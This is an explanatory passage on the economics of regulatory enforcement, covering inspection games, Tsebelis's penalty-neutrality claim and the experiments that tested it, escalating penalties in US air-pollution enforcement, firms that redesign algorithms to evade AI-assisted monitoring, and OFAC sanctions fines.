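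A real agency would run out of inspectors sooner. If it can inspect only half the time, it can hold violations at 20% as long as G is below 12.5. Above that, the firm does better to violate even if the agency inspects as often as it can, and the violation rate jumps to 100%. If firms' gains from violating grow steadily, an agency may therefore see its workload rise for years with no change in compliance before compliance suddenly collapses.

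The last two rows show what happens when the regulator gains less from catching a violator. When a catch is worth 2 to the regulator instead of 5, half of all firms violate, because an inspection isn't worth its cost if fewer do. When a catch is worth less than an inspection costs, the regulator never inspects and every firm violates. A larger fine doesn't change either result.

### The claim that penalties have no effect

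Raising the fine from 25 to 50 halves inspections and leaves violations at 20%. Tsebelis proved this for police and public in 1989 and titled his next article on the subject *Penalty has no Impact on Crime* (1990). He accepted that people offend less just after a penalty goes up, but the police then find less to do and cut their patrols, and offending returns to its old level. Welfare policies that make honest life more attractive fail to reduce offending in the model for the same reason.

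Tsebelis (1991), in *The Effect of Fines on Regulated Industries*, extended the argument to firms. Earlier researchers had taken the chance of being caught as given and concluded that larger fines improve compliance. Tsebelis argued that, under a wide range of conditions, neither the fine nor the strictness of the standard affects what firms do. A larger fine or a laxer standard only leads the agency to enforce less often. A laxer standard has this effect because it costs less to meet, which lowers G and therefore the inspection rate, G/L. A larger fine may even leave the public slightly worse off. In the example, it raises the share of firms that violate and escape from 12% to 16%.

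If this is right, a legislature that wants fewer violations should change the agency's payoffs, by making inspections cheaper or by rewarding the agency more for catching violations. Heavier penalties would still save money on inspections.

Tsebelis argued that the two sides don't need to calculate their odds from each other's payoffs to reach the equilibrium, because the same rates emerge if people switch to whichever choice has recently worked better. His *Penalty and Crime* (1993) reaches the same conclusion from two more models, one in which each side is unsure about the other and one in which they have more than two options.

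Tsebelis's result applies only where the fine exceeds the gain and the agency has enough inspectors, and those conditions fail for many of the firms with most at stake. If G is 30, raising the fine from 25 to 75 cuts the violation rate from 100% to 20%. If G is 20 and the agency can inspect only half the time, doubling the fine from 25 to 50 has the same effect, because it lowers the required inspection rate from 80% to 40%. So the theory is no reason to leave fines low for a firm in the deterrence trap. Weissing and Ostrom found that the result holds only in some cases, but they still thought that Tsebelis's main criticism of Becker's approach had withstood the objections to it.

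Field evidence on whether penalties deter is inconclusive. Tsebelis cited a 1978 review for the National Academy of Sciences, which found too little evidence to confirm that they do, as indirect support for his argument that they do not. This support is weak, because a modest deterrent effect that is hard to measure would have led to much the same finding. Legislatures also tend to raise penalties when crime is rising, which can hide any deterrent effect. *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) reports that later field studies still disagree.

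Rauhut and Junker also describe an objection that the political scientist William Bianco made in a 1990 exchange with Tsebelis. If the same two parties meet repeatedly, they can agree that one won't offend and the other won't inspect. Both gain, since one avoids fines and the other saves the cost of inspections. A heavier penalty makes such a deal easier to sustain, so it does reduce crime. Tsebelis thought these deals plausible only in small towns, with few police officers and few inhabitants, and Rauhut and Junker agreed. But an agency that has supervised the same dozen companies for 20 years also deals repeatedly with a few parties, so the objection is stronger for regulated industries than for street crime.

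### Rewarding the inspector

The prediction also changes if the agency can commit to an inspection rate and let firms see it. With G at 10 and L at 25, a commitment to inspect 41% of the time means that firms lose on average by violating, so violations fall to zero. Tsebelis considered a police force that plans in this way, but assumed that it would cut its patrols once people obeyed. A fixed budget or a published inspection schedule could prevent those cuts.

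Luciano Andreozzi's *Inspection games with long-run inspectors* (2010) studin a model a long-run inspector who faces a population of short-sighted offenders. In earlier work on inspectors who move first, Andreozzi had found that giving them stronger incentives to enforce the law increases violations, which is the opposite of what Tsebelis's advice would suggest.

This can happen in a small example with the same numbers, where the inspector also loses 3 in blame for every violation, caught or not. Inspecting just over 40% of the time deters every firm and costs the inspector 0.4 per firm. Inspecting just under 40% of the time lets every firm violate, and the inspector catches four in ten. If a catch is worth 5, the second policy earns 1.6 per firm from inspections but loses 3 in blame, a net loss of 1.4, so the inspector prefers to deter. If a catch is worth 10, inspections earn 3.6, which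 leaves a net gain of 0.6, so the inspector prefers to let firms violate. If the inspector could not commit to an inspection rate in advance, the same rise in the value of a catch would have halved violations, from 20% to 10%. Bonuses for catches therefore look sensible for an agency that reacts to firms from day to day, but risky for one that sets its inspection policy in advance.

### What people do when the fine changes

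Rauhut and Junker tested Tsebelis's claim with 196 people at the University of Leipzig. The participants first earned money in a knowledge quiz. The experimenters then made half of them potential thieves and half inspectors, and regrouped them at random in each of 30 rounds. A thief could gain 5 points by stealing from another participant, who lost 10. An inspector could pay 5 points to check on one potential thief and received 10 for exposing a theft. The fine was 6 points for half the rounds and 25 for the other half, rising midway in some sessions and falling in others.

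With these payoffs, the theory predicts theft half the time at either fine, since k/b is 5/10. Inspections should fall from 83% at the lower fine to 20% at the higher one. The table compares these predictions with the results. Each observed range covers the middle half of the rounds.

| | Fine of 6 | Fine of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| **Inspection rate**, predicted | 83% | 20% |
| Observed, fine raised midway | 48–56% | 31–40% |
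| Observed, fine lowered midway | 54–64% | 42–56% |
| **Theft rate**, predicted | 50% | 50% |
| Observed, fine raised midway | 54–66% | 33–46% |
| Observed, fine lowered midway | 64–72% | 44–52% |

Inspectors inspected less often when the fine was higher, as Tsebelis said they would, but the drop was much smaller than predicted. Theft also fell, which he said would not happen.

Potential thieves and inspectors both passed up money. At the low fine, stealing brought a gain of 5 points and an expected loss of less than 4, yet about a third of the potential thieves did not steal. At the high fine, the expected loss was nearly 8 points or more, and between a third and a half of them stole anyway. Honesty could explain the restraint at the low fine but not the theft at the high one. Inspectors also checked too rarely when theft was common.

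To explain the pattern, Rauhut and Junker simulated players who learn from experience, and varied how randomly they made decisions. Players with no randomness swung widely around the predicted rates but matched them on average. Those whose decisions were about half random resembled the people in Leipzig. Rauhut and Junker concluded that penalties deter because people are imperfectly rational, reversing the usual view that penalties fail for that reason. They acknowledged that their results depend on the kind of randomness they assumed, so the fit shows only that this explanation is possible. *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (Rauhut 2009) reports that people learned only slowly. It also covers 196 subjects and probably describes the same experiment. With 15 rounds at each fine, people may not have had time to reach the equilibrium.

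Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, tested the other half of the theory with 200 new subjects by changing the inspectors' incentives. The theory predicts that a larger b will reduce theft and leave the inspection rate unchanged. Theft did fall, but inspections also rose. This suggests that people respond to their own incentives as well as their opponent's, whereas in the equilibrium only the opponent's matter. The fall in theft is more useful for regulation because it supports the view that an enforcer with little to gain will face more violations. It does not contradict Andreozzi, since Rauhut's prediction comes from the game in which nobody commits in advance.

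### Fines and bonuses

A regulator could also reward firms that comply. Nosenzo and colleagues compared such bonuses with fines in *Encouraging compliance* (2014). In their version of the inspection game, theory predicts that fines reduce violations and bonuses increase them. In the experiment, fines did reduce violations, but bonuses had a much weaker effect than predicted.

Neither prediction matches Tsebelis's, probably because the regulator itself receives the fine or pays the bonus. If the regulator keeps the fine, each catch is worth more to it. With an inspection cost k of 1, raising the value of a catch, b, from 5 to 10 cuts violations from 20% to 10%. An agency whose fines go to the treasury lacks this extra motive to inspect. If the regulator must pay a bonus to every compliant firm it inspects, it has less reason to inspect. A bonus of 3 raises the violation rate from 20% to 50%,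 because inspecting an honest firm now costs 4 instead of 1. People in the laboratory seem to give this indirect effect less weight than the theory assumes.

### Reluctant judges

Inspectors in the inspection game inspect less to save money, whereas judges in the experiment by Feess and colleagues punished less because they feared punishing the innocent. The experiment, held in Bonn, had 144 participants, 94% of them students. The low fine was half the sum at stake, and the high fine was one and a half times that sum. In the condition where guilt was uncertain, the money meant for charity disappeared half the time even if the participant who could steal it had not done so.

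Among judges who made a single decision, 58% chose to punish at the low fine and 31% at the high fine. Other judges stated what they would do for every possible number of thieves in the room. If nine of the twelve potential thieves had taken the money at both fines, tripling the fine would have lowered the punishment rate only from 79% to 76%. But about nine took it at the low fine and about five at the high one, and the rate fell to 49%. Most of the fall therefore occurred because the higher fine deterred theft, which made it more likely that missing money was an accident and the suspect was innocent.

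The change in the judges' behaviour weakened the effect of the higher fine but did not cancel it. Potential thieves in a separate group said what they would do for each possible number of strict judges. If the judges had not changed their behaviour, the higher fine would have cut theft from 34% to 12%. Because they did, theft fell only to 27%.

Clear evidence deterred theft more than tripling the fine did. Among potential thieves who made a single decision, 78% took the money when the fine was low and the evidence ambiguous. The higher fine reduced this to 44%, but clear evidence with the low fine reduced it to 17%. A regulator that raises its fines may therefore also need to spend more on evidence, especially if its officials or the courts dislike penalising a firm that might be blameless.

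### Whether violators notice

Tsebelis's argument depends on would-be violators finding out that enforcement has slackened. Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach (2026) examined this step in *Opening the Black Box* with 675 people, about 31% of them non-students, in groups of three. One person could take 1,500 points (nearly €9) meant for the German Red Cross. Another paid for a detection probability between 25% and 85%. A taker who was caught had to return the money and pay a fine of 100, 700, 1,300 or 1,900 points. The would-be taker saw the fine but not the detection probability. The third person chose the fine in some groups, the person who paid for detection chose it in others, and a computer drew it at random in the rest.

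When a person had chosen the fine, enforcers chose higher detection probabilities at higher fines, the opposite of what Tsebelis's model predicts. If the same person chose both the fine and the detection probability, this may only mean that strict people are strict about everything. The evidence from groups where different people chose them is thin, because only 11 of the 77 groups had either of the two highest fines. Enforcers also gained no money from catching a thief, so a purely selfish one would always have bought the lowest detection probability. Those who bought a higher one must have cared about the charity or about punishing theft.

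The potential takers did not see the connection between fines and detection. About a third expected more detection at higher fines, a third expected less, and the rest expected no change or had no consistent view, so the average expectation hardly changed. Yet the researchers estimate that roughly seven in ten took the money at the lowest fine and three in ten at a fine of 1,300. Becker's simple model describes these people fairly well, since they treated the probability of detection as given and responded to the fine. If violators cannot see how often the enforcer inspects, a cut in inspections doesn't encourage them to violate, and the heavier fine still deters them.

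When the fine was 100 points, taking the money raised a person's expected earnings even at the highest detection probability, because an 85% chance of losing 1,600 points is an expected loss of 1,360, less than the 1,500 gained. About three in ten people still left the money for the charity. Such restraint may be less common among companies whose competitors are violating the rule and undercutting their prices.

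### From students to firms

Laboratory experiments are useful here mainly because the experimenter sets the fine. Outside the laboratory, penalties usually change for a reason that may also affect violations. The experiments give fairly good evidence that enforcers respond to the fine as well as to the number of violators, and that heavier fines still deter violations. They don't show how much a given fine would deter a company, because participants had little at stake. Those in the Bonn experiment took home about €14, and nobody in any of these studies could lose a business.

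Some differences suggest that fines would deter firms less than they deter students. A large company can hire former officials to estimate how often the agency inspects, so it is more likely to notice when enforcement slackens. It also has years to learn, while the Leipzig participants had 30 rounds. Both differences should bring its behaviour closer to Tsebelis's equilibrium. But a firm's managers may fear bad publicity or dismissal more than the fine, so the L they respond to could be larger than the one in the statute.

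The experiments also left out much of what a powerful firm can do. The accused could not appeal, lobby or threaten to close a factory, and punishing them did the enforcer no harm. The Leipzig inspectors could not track individual players' records, because the computer regrouped the players after every round. An agency that visits the same plants year after year can concentrate its inspections on those that have cheated before, which gives firms a reason to comply even when the immediate fine is small.

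## US air pollution enforcement and penalties that rise with repeat violations

In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington described a puzzle in American pollution control. The EPA and state agencies seldom pursued the violations they found, and the fines they did impose were small compared with the cost of compliance, yet firms seemed to comply most of the time. Heyes's (2000) survey of the research, *Implementing Environmental Regulation*, gives Connecticut as a typical case from Harrington's data. The state recorded about 800 violations in an average year but imposed penalties in only 21 cases. Those penalties averaged $221, which comes to less than $6 per violation when spread across all known violations.

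Official records may overstate compliance, which would explain part of the puzzle. Heyes warns that agencies count a plant as compliant until somebody shows otherwise. In 1979 the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, estimated that only 3% of the plants listed as fully compliant with air pollution limits actually were. A White House study found that 65% of industrial sources violated the limits, but only 11% of the time. The two estimates are hard to reconcile, and the second still leaves a lot of compliance to explain.

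### Harrington's two groups

In Harrington's explanation, a firm cares about how the agency will treat it in future as well as about today's fine. In his model, firms start in an ordinary group, with few inspections and small fines. When an inspector finds a violation there, the agency moves the firm to a target group, with frequent inspections and heavy fines. The firm can leave the target group only after an inspector finds it complying, and the agency then releases it with probability u.

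The numbers below come from *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006), a laboratory test of the model.

| | Ordinary group | Target group |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of inspection each round | 20% | 50% |
| Fine if an inspector finds a violation | 50 | 300 |
| Average fine per round for a firm that violates | 10 | 150 |

If a firm saves 200 in compliance costs each round by violating (G = 200), fines alone can't make it comply, because the expected fine (p × L) is only 150 even in the target group. But complying while in the target group also gives the firm a chance of release from it.

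To see what release is worth, suppose the firm gives each round 90% of the weight of the round before. If it stays in the target group and always violates, its expected fines add up to 150/(1 − 0.9), or 1,500. If it always violates but starts in the ordinary group, it pays 10 on average in the first round and then has a 20% chance of moving to the target group. Its total, A, therefore satisfies

A = 10 + 0.9 × (0.2 × 1,500 + 0.8 × A),

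which gives A = 1,000. Release saves the firm the difference, 500. Call this saving V, and write δ (the Greek letter delta) for the 90% weight on the next round. A firm in the target group does better to comply when

p × L + δ × p × u × V > G.

This is the deterrence condition with an extra term for the chance of release. If u is 90%, the left side is 150 + 202.5 = 352.5, so the firm with 200 to gain complies. Economists call the extra incentive "enforcement leverage".

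Once released from the target group, the firm violates again. The threat of being sent back does not deter it, because the worst outcome there is having to comply, which obeying the rule in the ordinary group would require anyway. Only firms whose gain from violating is below 10, the average fine in the ordinary group, comply in both groups. Firms with a gain between 10 and 352 violate in the ordinary group and comply in the target group. Firms with a gain above 352 never comply.

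The firm in the example spends 31% of its time in the target group, where it complies, and pays about 7 per round in fines. Its behaviour would look to an outsider like Harrington's puzzle, because it often spends 200 to comply even though it is hardly ever fined. If the agency kept every firm in the target group permanently, it would have to inspect 50% of them each round instead of 29%, and this firm would never comply.

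### How far leverage stretches

Slower release keeps firms in the target group longer, which raises compliance as long as they still find release worth pursuing. The table shows the lowest chance of release at which a firm still finds it worth pursuing, and the share of the time the firm then complies, with the same fines and inspection rates as before.

| Gain (G) | Lowest workable release chance (u) | Share of time the firm complies |
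|---|---|---|
| 160 | 4% | 90% |
| 200 | 22% | 64% |
| 300 | 67% | 38% |
| 370 | 98% | 29% |
| Over 375 | None | 0% |

A firm that gains 370 from violating would do so even if it were certain to be fined 300 every round, yet leverage can make it comply more than a quarter of the time. The agency has to offer the firm almost immediate release from the target group, and the firm violates again as soon as it is released. If the gain exceeds 375, even certain release does not make the firm comply. It stays in the target group permanently and treats the average fine of 150 as a business expense.

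Changing the inspection rates would move that limit only so far. A firm will not comply even once if one round of compliance costs more than all the fines it would ever pay by violating. If the top fine is 300, detection is certain and each round still counts for 90% as much as the one before, those fines add up to 3,000. Escalating fines therefore fail completely against a firm that gains more than ten times the top fine per round, and they usually fail at much smaller gains. To deter such a firm, the last penalty has to be more severe than a fine, such as the loss of its operating licence.

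The scheme works partly because it is lenient towards first offenders. If the fine in the ordinary group rose from 50 to 300, firms with gains of up to 60 would comply all the time, but release from the target group would be worth less to all other firms, so the largest gain at which a firm complies in that group would fall from 352 to 280. Heyes concludes that if the agency is letting known violators off to preserve its leverage, the lawsuits that American environmental statutes allow private citizens to bring against them may reduce compliance.

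The agency also needs to know what compliance costs each firm. *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted* (Raymond, 1999) showed that Harrington's results depend heavily on assuming that firms are identical and their costs are known. An agency that assumed every firm's gain was 200 would set the release chance at 22%. A firm with a gain of 210 would then never comply, while one with a gain of 160 would get out about five times as fast as necessary.

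Other researchers have proposed a third group that firms can never leave. Cason and Gangadharan note that this could cut violations dramatically, but only if inspectors never accuse a compliant firm by mistake. If they sometimes do, every firm eventually enters the permanent group and the agency has to inspect them all.

*Regulatory dealing* (Heyes and Rickman, 1999) offers a different explanation of the puzzle, in which the agency tolerates violations of one rule in exchange for compliance with another. Suppose a firm must obey two rules, each costing 15 to comply with, and the maximum penalty for breaking either is 10. If the agency punishes every violation, the firm breaks both rules and pays 20. If the agency offers to ignore one violation in return for compliance with the other rule, the firm accepts, because 15 is less than 20. The same offer does harm if compliance costs less than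 10 per rule, because the firm would otherwise have obeyed both. Harrington's model also explains why an agency might rationally overlook violations, and an agency could be using both strategies at once.

### The laboratory test

Cason and Gangadharan had 114 Purdue University undergraduates play the firm, with a computer as the inspector. Each student made 61 decisions across seven combinations of compliance cost and chance of release. After every round, the same combination had a 90% chance of continuing, which gave students a reason to think ahead. The table covers their decisions in the target group.

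| Gain (G) | Release chance (u) | Predicted violation rate | Observed violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 90% | 0% | 15% |
| 100 | 90% | 0% | 18% |
| 100 | 10% | 0% | 22% |
| 200 | 90% | 0% | 37% |
| 200 | 10% | 100% | 49% |
| 375 | 90% | 100% | 64% |
| 375 | 10% | 100% | 81% |

Violation rates rise in roughly the predicted order but never jump from 0% to 100%. Leverage matters most when the gain is 200, because the average fine is too small to deter violations and only the prospect of release can. Raising the chance of release from 10% to 90% should have eliminated violations there, but it lowered them by only 12 percentage points, or 18 among students who had already played several other combinations. In the ordinary group, students violated between 73% and 93% of the time when theory predicted they always would.

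A model in which people make mistakes, but fewer when more is at stake, fitted the results much better than one with risk aversion, which did not explain the gap. Rauhut and Junker gave a similar explanation for their Leipzig results. Under the scheme that Harrington found best, a firm in the target group only just prefers to comply. People who make mistakes when two options are almost equally good would then often violate the rules, so a real agency would need to make the advantage of complying clearer.

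When the gain was 375, a higher chance of release reduced violations even though complying lost the students money. This is weak evidence for using escalation against firms with very large gains, because a company's accountants would probably notice the loss.

### High-priority violators

The EPA's enforcement of the Clean Air Act resembles Harrington's scheme, with an extra level. *Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) studies a period when the agency classed a plant as compliant, a regular violator or, after serious or repeated violations, a high-priority violator. A high-priority violator had to fix every outstanding problem before the agency would remove the label.

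In 2011, a large Texas oil refinery leaked benzene and other pollutants after a valve that should have been open was closed and pressure built up in a pipeline. Regulators made the refinery a high-priority violator. When it had a minor release in 2012, similar to earlier ones, they doubled the fine because of that status. More releases and enhanced fines followed until the refinery made two investments in pollution control, and in 2013 it returned to normal scrutiny.

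Blundell and colleagues assembled records on 107,705 plants in seven heavily polluting sectors from 2007 to 2013. The table gives averages per plant per quarter.

| | Compliant | Regular violator | High-priority violator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of inspection | 8.5% | 23.4% | 39.6% |
| Average fine, counting zeros | $40 | $610 | $8,050 |
| Chance of a new violation | 0.3% | 3.2% | 9.3% |
| Chance of investing in pollution control | Not counted | 4.9% | 17.5% |

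Inspectors visited plants in good standing in 8.5% of quarters, but new violations were discovered in only 0.3% of quarters. Unless inspectors missed a great deal, most of these plants were obeying the rules, unlike the mid-cost firms in Harrington's model, which violate whenever they are in the ordinary group. Blundell and colleagues therefore treat violations as partly bad luck, as at the refinery, and focus on how soon a plant pays to fix the problem.

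High-priority violators may pay more simply because they pollute more, so the averages can't show what escalation achieves. Blundell and colleagues therefore modeled a plant that weighs the cost of investing now against the inspections and fines it can expect if it waits. They used the records to estimate how regulators treat each kind of plant, then inferred the plants' costs from when they invested. On average, investing was as burdensome as a $480,000 fine. A quarter as a high-priority violator was as burdensome as a $10,900 fine, on top of the actual fines and inspections, perhaps because the label damaged the plant's reputation. In survey data, actual spending on such investments was $1.1m or more, which suggests that each dollar of fines costs a plant two or three dollars, including legal fees and the cost of dealing with publicity.

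They then simulated an agency that fined all violators alike and attached no extra burden to high-priority status. With the same total fines, pollution damage would rise by 164%. To keep damage at its actual level, the agency would have to raise total fines by 519%. Penalties that rise with repeat violations are therefore a large benefit to an agency that has reason to limit fines, whether because of legal limits or because closing plants over small infractions would lose it political support.

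How much escalation helps depends on how much plants differ. In the working-paper version of the study, whose totals differ slightly, removing escalation raises the share of plants in high-priority status from 1.3% to 30%. If all plants have the same costs, the share rises only to about 5%, and damage increases by roughly a fifth. Blundell and colleagues prefer the version with varied costs because it better matches plants' repeated investments. In that version, escalation works partly because plants with cheap repairs make them while fines are low, so only the rest go on to face heavy fines. Raymond's objection thus applies to an agency that tries to fine-tune a single probability of release, whereas differences between firms can make a rising scale of fines more useful.

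In simulations, escalating penalties more steeply by doubling the fines on high-priority violators reduced pollution damage by less than 3%. Fining every violator for the full extra damage it caused reduced damage by 13%, but total fines were 182 times as high.

### One plant's fine and its neighbours

Fining one plant also affects compliance at others. Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, studied water pollution from 217 large pulp and paper mills between 1988 and 1996. The mills reported their discharges every month, so regulators could see violations without an inspection. In the year after a regulator fined one mill, the statewide violation rate fell by about two-thirds. The other mills improved almost as much as the fined mill.

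Shimshack and Ward attribute this to the regulator's reputation. Local officials had wide discretion and punished few of the violations they knew about, so mills were unsure how likely they were to be punished and learned from what happened to other mills. Warnings and formal orders without a fine had no detectable effect, and an extra inspection did much less than an extra fine. Slightly over 2% of mills violated in an average month, so a two-thirds fall in that rate is a drop of between one and two percentage points.

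Mills might have under-reported their discharges after seeing a neighbour fined. However, reported compliance after fines was much the same whether or not an inspector was present, and employees who falsified reports risked prison. The finding is therefore reasonably solid for this industry. A mill could still have cleaned up just for the inspector's visit, since inspectors had to discuss their plans with managers beforehand and the law prohibited purely random inspections.

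These results show a drawback of leniency that Harrington's model leaves out. In his model, firms know the inspection rates and fines exactly, so they learn nothing when the regulator lets another firm off for a first offense. If firms are guessing, each violation the regulator overlooks may persuade others that it will overlook theirs. A regulator can limit this risk by making its heavier treatment of repeat offenders visible. The EPA kept a watch list of high-priority violators that were slow to fix their problems. Reporters obtained and published the list, which seems to have made being on it more damaging.

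### Firms that redesign the violation

Penalties that rise with repeat violations depend on a record of past ones. A refinery cannot easily disguise a leak as something new, but a company that uses software to set prices or rank products may be able to disguise a repeat violation. If a regulator objects to one algorithm, the company can write another that has the same effect on customers, and the regulator must then find the violation again.

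*Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) models this situation as a game between a regulator and a firm. The regulator first commits to a detection technology. The firm then decides whether to engage in harmful conduct and, if the regulator detects and penalises it, whether to pay for a redesign. The game has three possible equilibria when penalties are capped. In full compliance, the firm never engages in the conduct. In harm until recognition, it violates until the regulator catches it, then stops. In persistent redesign, it pays each penalty, alters the conduct and continues.

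All three arise in a simplified example with invented numbers. The conduct earns the firm 10 a month, the capped fine is 30, a redesign costs 20, and the regulator has the same chance each month of catching whichever version is in use. If that chance is 5%, a version lasts 20 months on average and earns 200. Ignoring interest, the firm redesigns if a new version's expected earnings exceed the 50 it will cost in redesign and fine, so it redesigns when the monthly chance is below 20%. The original version needs no redesign, so its expected earnings only have to exceed the fine of 30, and they do when the monthly chance is below about 33%.

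| Monthly chance of detection | What the firm does |
|---|---|
| Below 20% | Persistent redesign |
| 20% to 33% | Harm until recognition |
| Above 33% | Full compliance |

If the regulator raises its chance of catching the firm from 5% to 15%, it has three times as many cases to handle, but customers are still harmed every month. At 21%, the firm gives up after its first penalty, and the harm lasts about five months on average. Jin and colleagues find a similar threshold in their model. AI monitoring ends persistent redesign only if the regulator invests enough, and smaller investments may add work without reducing total harm. The threshold rises if the firm can use AI to make redesign cheaper. In the example, cutting the redesign cost from 20 to 5 raises the threshold from 20% to 29%.

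More sensitive detection can also produce more alerts than officials can check. Suppose there are 100 violations and officials can review 50 alerts a month. If a system flags 40 real violations and 10 innocent firms, they can review every alert and catch all 40. If a more sensitive system flags 80 real violations and 320 innocent firms, they can review only 50 of the 400 alerts, and choosing at random they will catch about 10 violations. Jin and colleagues conclude that when review capacity is short, the rate of false alarms matters as much as the intensity of detection.

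*Adaptive Antitrust Agency Enforcement and the Use of AI*, a related law article, distinguishes detecting conduct from recognising it as a pattern the agency has seen before. It mentions phishing, robocalls and investment scams, where offenders constantly adapt even though the law is clear. Recognising these patterns would also let a regulator raise penalties for repeat offences. In the example with a 5% chance of detection, suppose the regulator recognises each redesign as a repeat offence and doubles the fine each time, from 30 to 60, 120 and then 240. The firm stops after the third fine, because another version would earn 200 and cost 260. If the law caps the fine at 150, another version never costs more than 170, so the firm keeps redesigning however many times the regulator catches it.

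## US economic sanctions and the banks and firms that must obey them

Economic sanctions are restrictions on trade or finance that one government, the sender, imposes to put pressure on another, the target. The target feels the pressure only if companies stop trading with it and moving its money, even though that business is profitable. The sender therefore has to enforce its foreign policy against banks and exporters, many of them based in its own country, and competitors in countries without sanctions may take the business they give up. Violations can be easy to hide, since a bank can delete a customer's name from a payment message.

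Here G is the profit on the forbidden trade plus the cost of checking customers. K includes any sales the sender's economy loses when the government drives one of its own firms out of the target's market.

### Why a government may spare its own firm

*When Are Sanctions Effective?* (Bapat and Kwon, 2014) models sanctions as a game between the government imposing them, one of its country's firms and the target, with foreign competitors ready to take the firm's customers. In outline, the government decides whether to impose sanctions, the firm whether to obey them, the government whether to punish a disobedient firm, and the target whether to give in.

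Suppose a firm supplies 40% of the target's market and secretly keeps selling there after the sanctions begin. If the government punishes the firm and forces it out, foreign competitors take its customers and may keep them after the sanctions end. A government that values those sales would rather not enforce the sanctions. The firm and the target can both foresee this, so the firm ignores the sanctions and the target concedes nothing.

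The government can restore the threat by giving enforcement to an independent agency that disregards the lost sales. Congress attempted a similar commitment with carmakers when it wrote emission deadlines into a statute.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how far delegation helps. Each percentage point of the market is worth 1 to the firm and 1 to its government. The target loses 1 per point if the firm stops supplying it, and would lose 20 by giving in. The government values the target's concession at 15. The agency catches half of all violations and imposes a penalty of 120, so a violating firm's expected loss, p × L, is 60.

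| Firm's market share | Would losing the firm make the target give in? | Would the government itself punish the firm? | Would the firm obey the agency? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | No | Yes | Yes |
| 40% | Yes | No | Yes |
| 80% | Yes | No | No |

Without the agency, the government would punish only a firm with less than 15% of the target's market, which is too small a share to make the target give in. With the agency, firms with up to 60% of the market obey. The target gives in when the share is above 20%, so sanctions can work between 20% and 60%. At lower shares, foreign competitors already supply most of what the target needs, and at higher shares the firm earns so much there that it would rather risk the penalty than obey. Bapat and Kwon's full model also indicates that sanctions are more likely to succeed when the sender's firm has a moderate share of the target's market.

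The model also implies that senders tend to impose sanctions only when sanctions are unlikely to work. In the example, a target facing a firm with 40% of its market would give in as soon as the sender threatened sanctions, so the sender would never have to impose them. The sender would impose them only at shares like 10% or 80%, perhaps to satisfy voters, and they would fail.

Bapat and Kwon tested the model's implications on the Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions (TIES) data set. TIES includes threats, which matters because a study of imposed sanctions alone would miss the targets that gave in early and make sanctions look weaker than they are. The record of whom governments punish is more direct evidence of whether they spare their own firms, since even a close match between market shares and outcomes would not show that they do.

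### From many small fines to a few large ones

The main American enforcer, the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), is part of the Treasury and so answers to the president, which makes it less independent than the agency in the example. In 2003 OFAC took 153 enforcement actions against companies, with an average penalty of $22,858. In 2018 it took seven, with an average of $8,231,676. The political scientist Bryan Early gives these figures in *Deterrence and Disclosure* (2019), a commentary for the American think tank CNAS, and describes the change as a shift from fishing to whale hunting.

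If the number of violators stayed the same, the probability of a penalty (p) fell by a factor of 22 and the average penalty (L) rose by a factor of 360, so the expected penalty rose about sixteenfold. This is close to the combination of rare detection and very large fines that is optimal in Becker's model. But the 2018 average is high mainly because the French bank Société Générale paid $53m. The other six penalties averaged less than $1m.

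Early and Preble (2020), in *Going Fishing versus Hunting Whales*, trace the change in US sanctions enforcement to the George W. Bush administration's shift in attention from Cuba to Iran. That shift motivated a 2007 law that greatly increased the maximum penalty for each violation, to $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. OFAC made full use of the law under Barack Obama.

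A maximum penalty based on the size of the transaction has the advantage of growing with the firm's gain, G. A bank that earns 1% on a forbidden $10m payment gains $100,000 and risks a penalty of $20m, so any detection probability, p, above 0.5% deters it if OFAC imposes the maximum. The same probability is enough for a $1bn payment. If the maximum were fixed at $250,000, a $25m payment would earn the bank as much as it could lose. The formula works less well for trade with high profit margins, since a firm that earns 20% on each deal complies only if p is above 10%. The penalty may also be more than a firm can pay, whatever its margin.

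Early and Preble also compared enforcement under three presidents.

| | Bush, 2003–2008 | Obama, 2009–2016 | Trump, 2017–2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcement actions per year | 90 | 20 | 16, then 7 |
| Share of actions against foreign firms | 4% | 20% | 43% |
| Average fine on US firms | $31,658 | $2,275,100 | $934,932 |

They concluded that OFAC's strategy changes with each administration to suit the president's preferences, which the agency in Bapat and Kwon's argument would not do. But the treatment of foreign firms fits the model's premise that governments protect their own firms. Under Obama the average fine on a foreign firm was $139m, about 60 times the average for an American one, and no American firm loses market share when a foreign bank is fined. Favouritism may not explain the whole gap, because some of the foreign banks had deliberately hidden huge numbers of payments.

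Preble and Early later studied 207 penalised firms to see whether OFAC also uses reputation. According to a summary of their results in *How the U.S. Secures Broad Compliance with Little Action* (Olson, 2026), American firms with the highest public profile were fined about six times as much as those with the lowest. Among foreign firms, the ratio was about 18. Preble and Early argue that managers judge a risk by the examples they can easily remember, and that a frightening example makes them neglect how unlikely such an event is. If so, a large fine on a famous company would deter many others.

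The study compared two fines from October 2020 to check that famous names attract more attention. The little-known Generali Global Assistance paid $5.86m and appeared in seven news reports. Berkshire Hathaway, Warren Buffett's company, paid $4.14m but appeared in 113 more reports. Two companies are a small sample, but the difference is large and unsurprising. As Olson points out, the study did not test whether other firms then changed their behaviour.

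OFAC's figures cannot settle that question either. Actions may have fallen from 153 to seven because firms became more obedient, because OFAC looked less hard, or because it dealt with more cases privately. Shimshack and Ward could measure the effect of a fine on neighbouring paper mills because every mill reported its discharges each month. Nobody has a similar record of forbidden payments, so the case that whale hunting improves compliance rests mainly on theory and on what compliance staff say about their fears.

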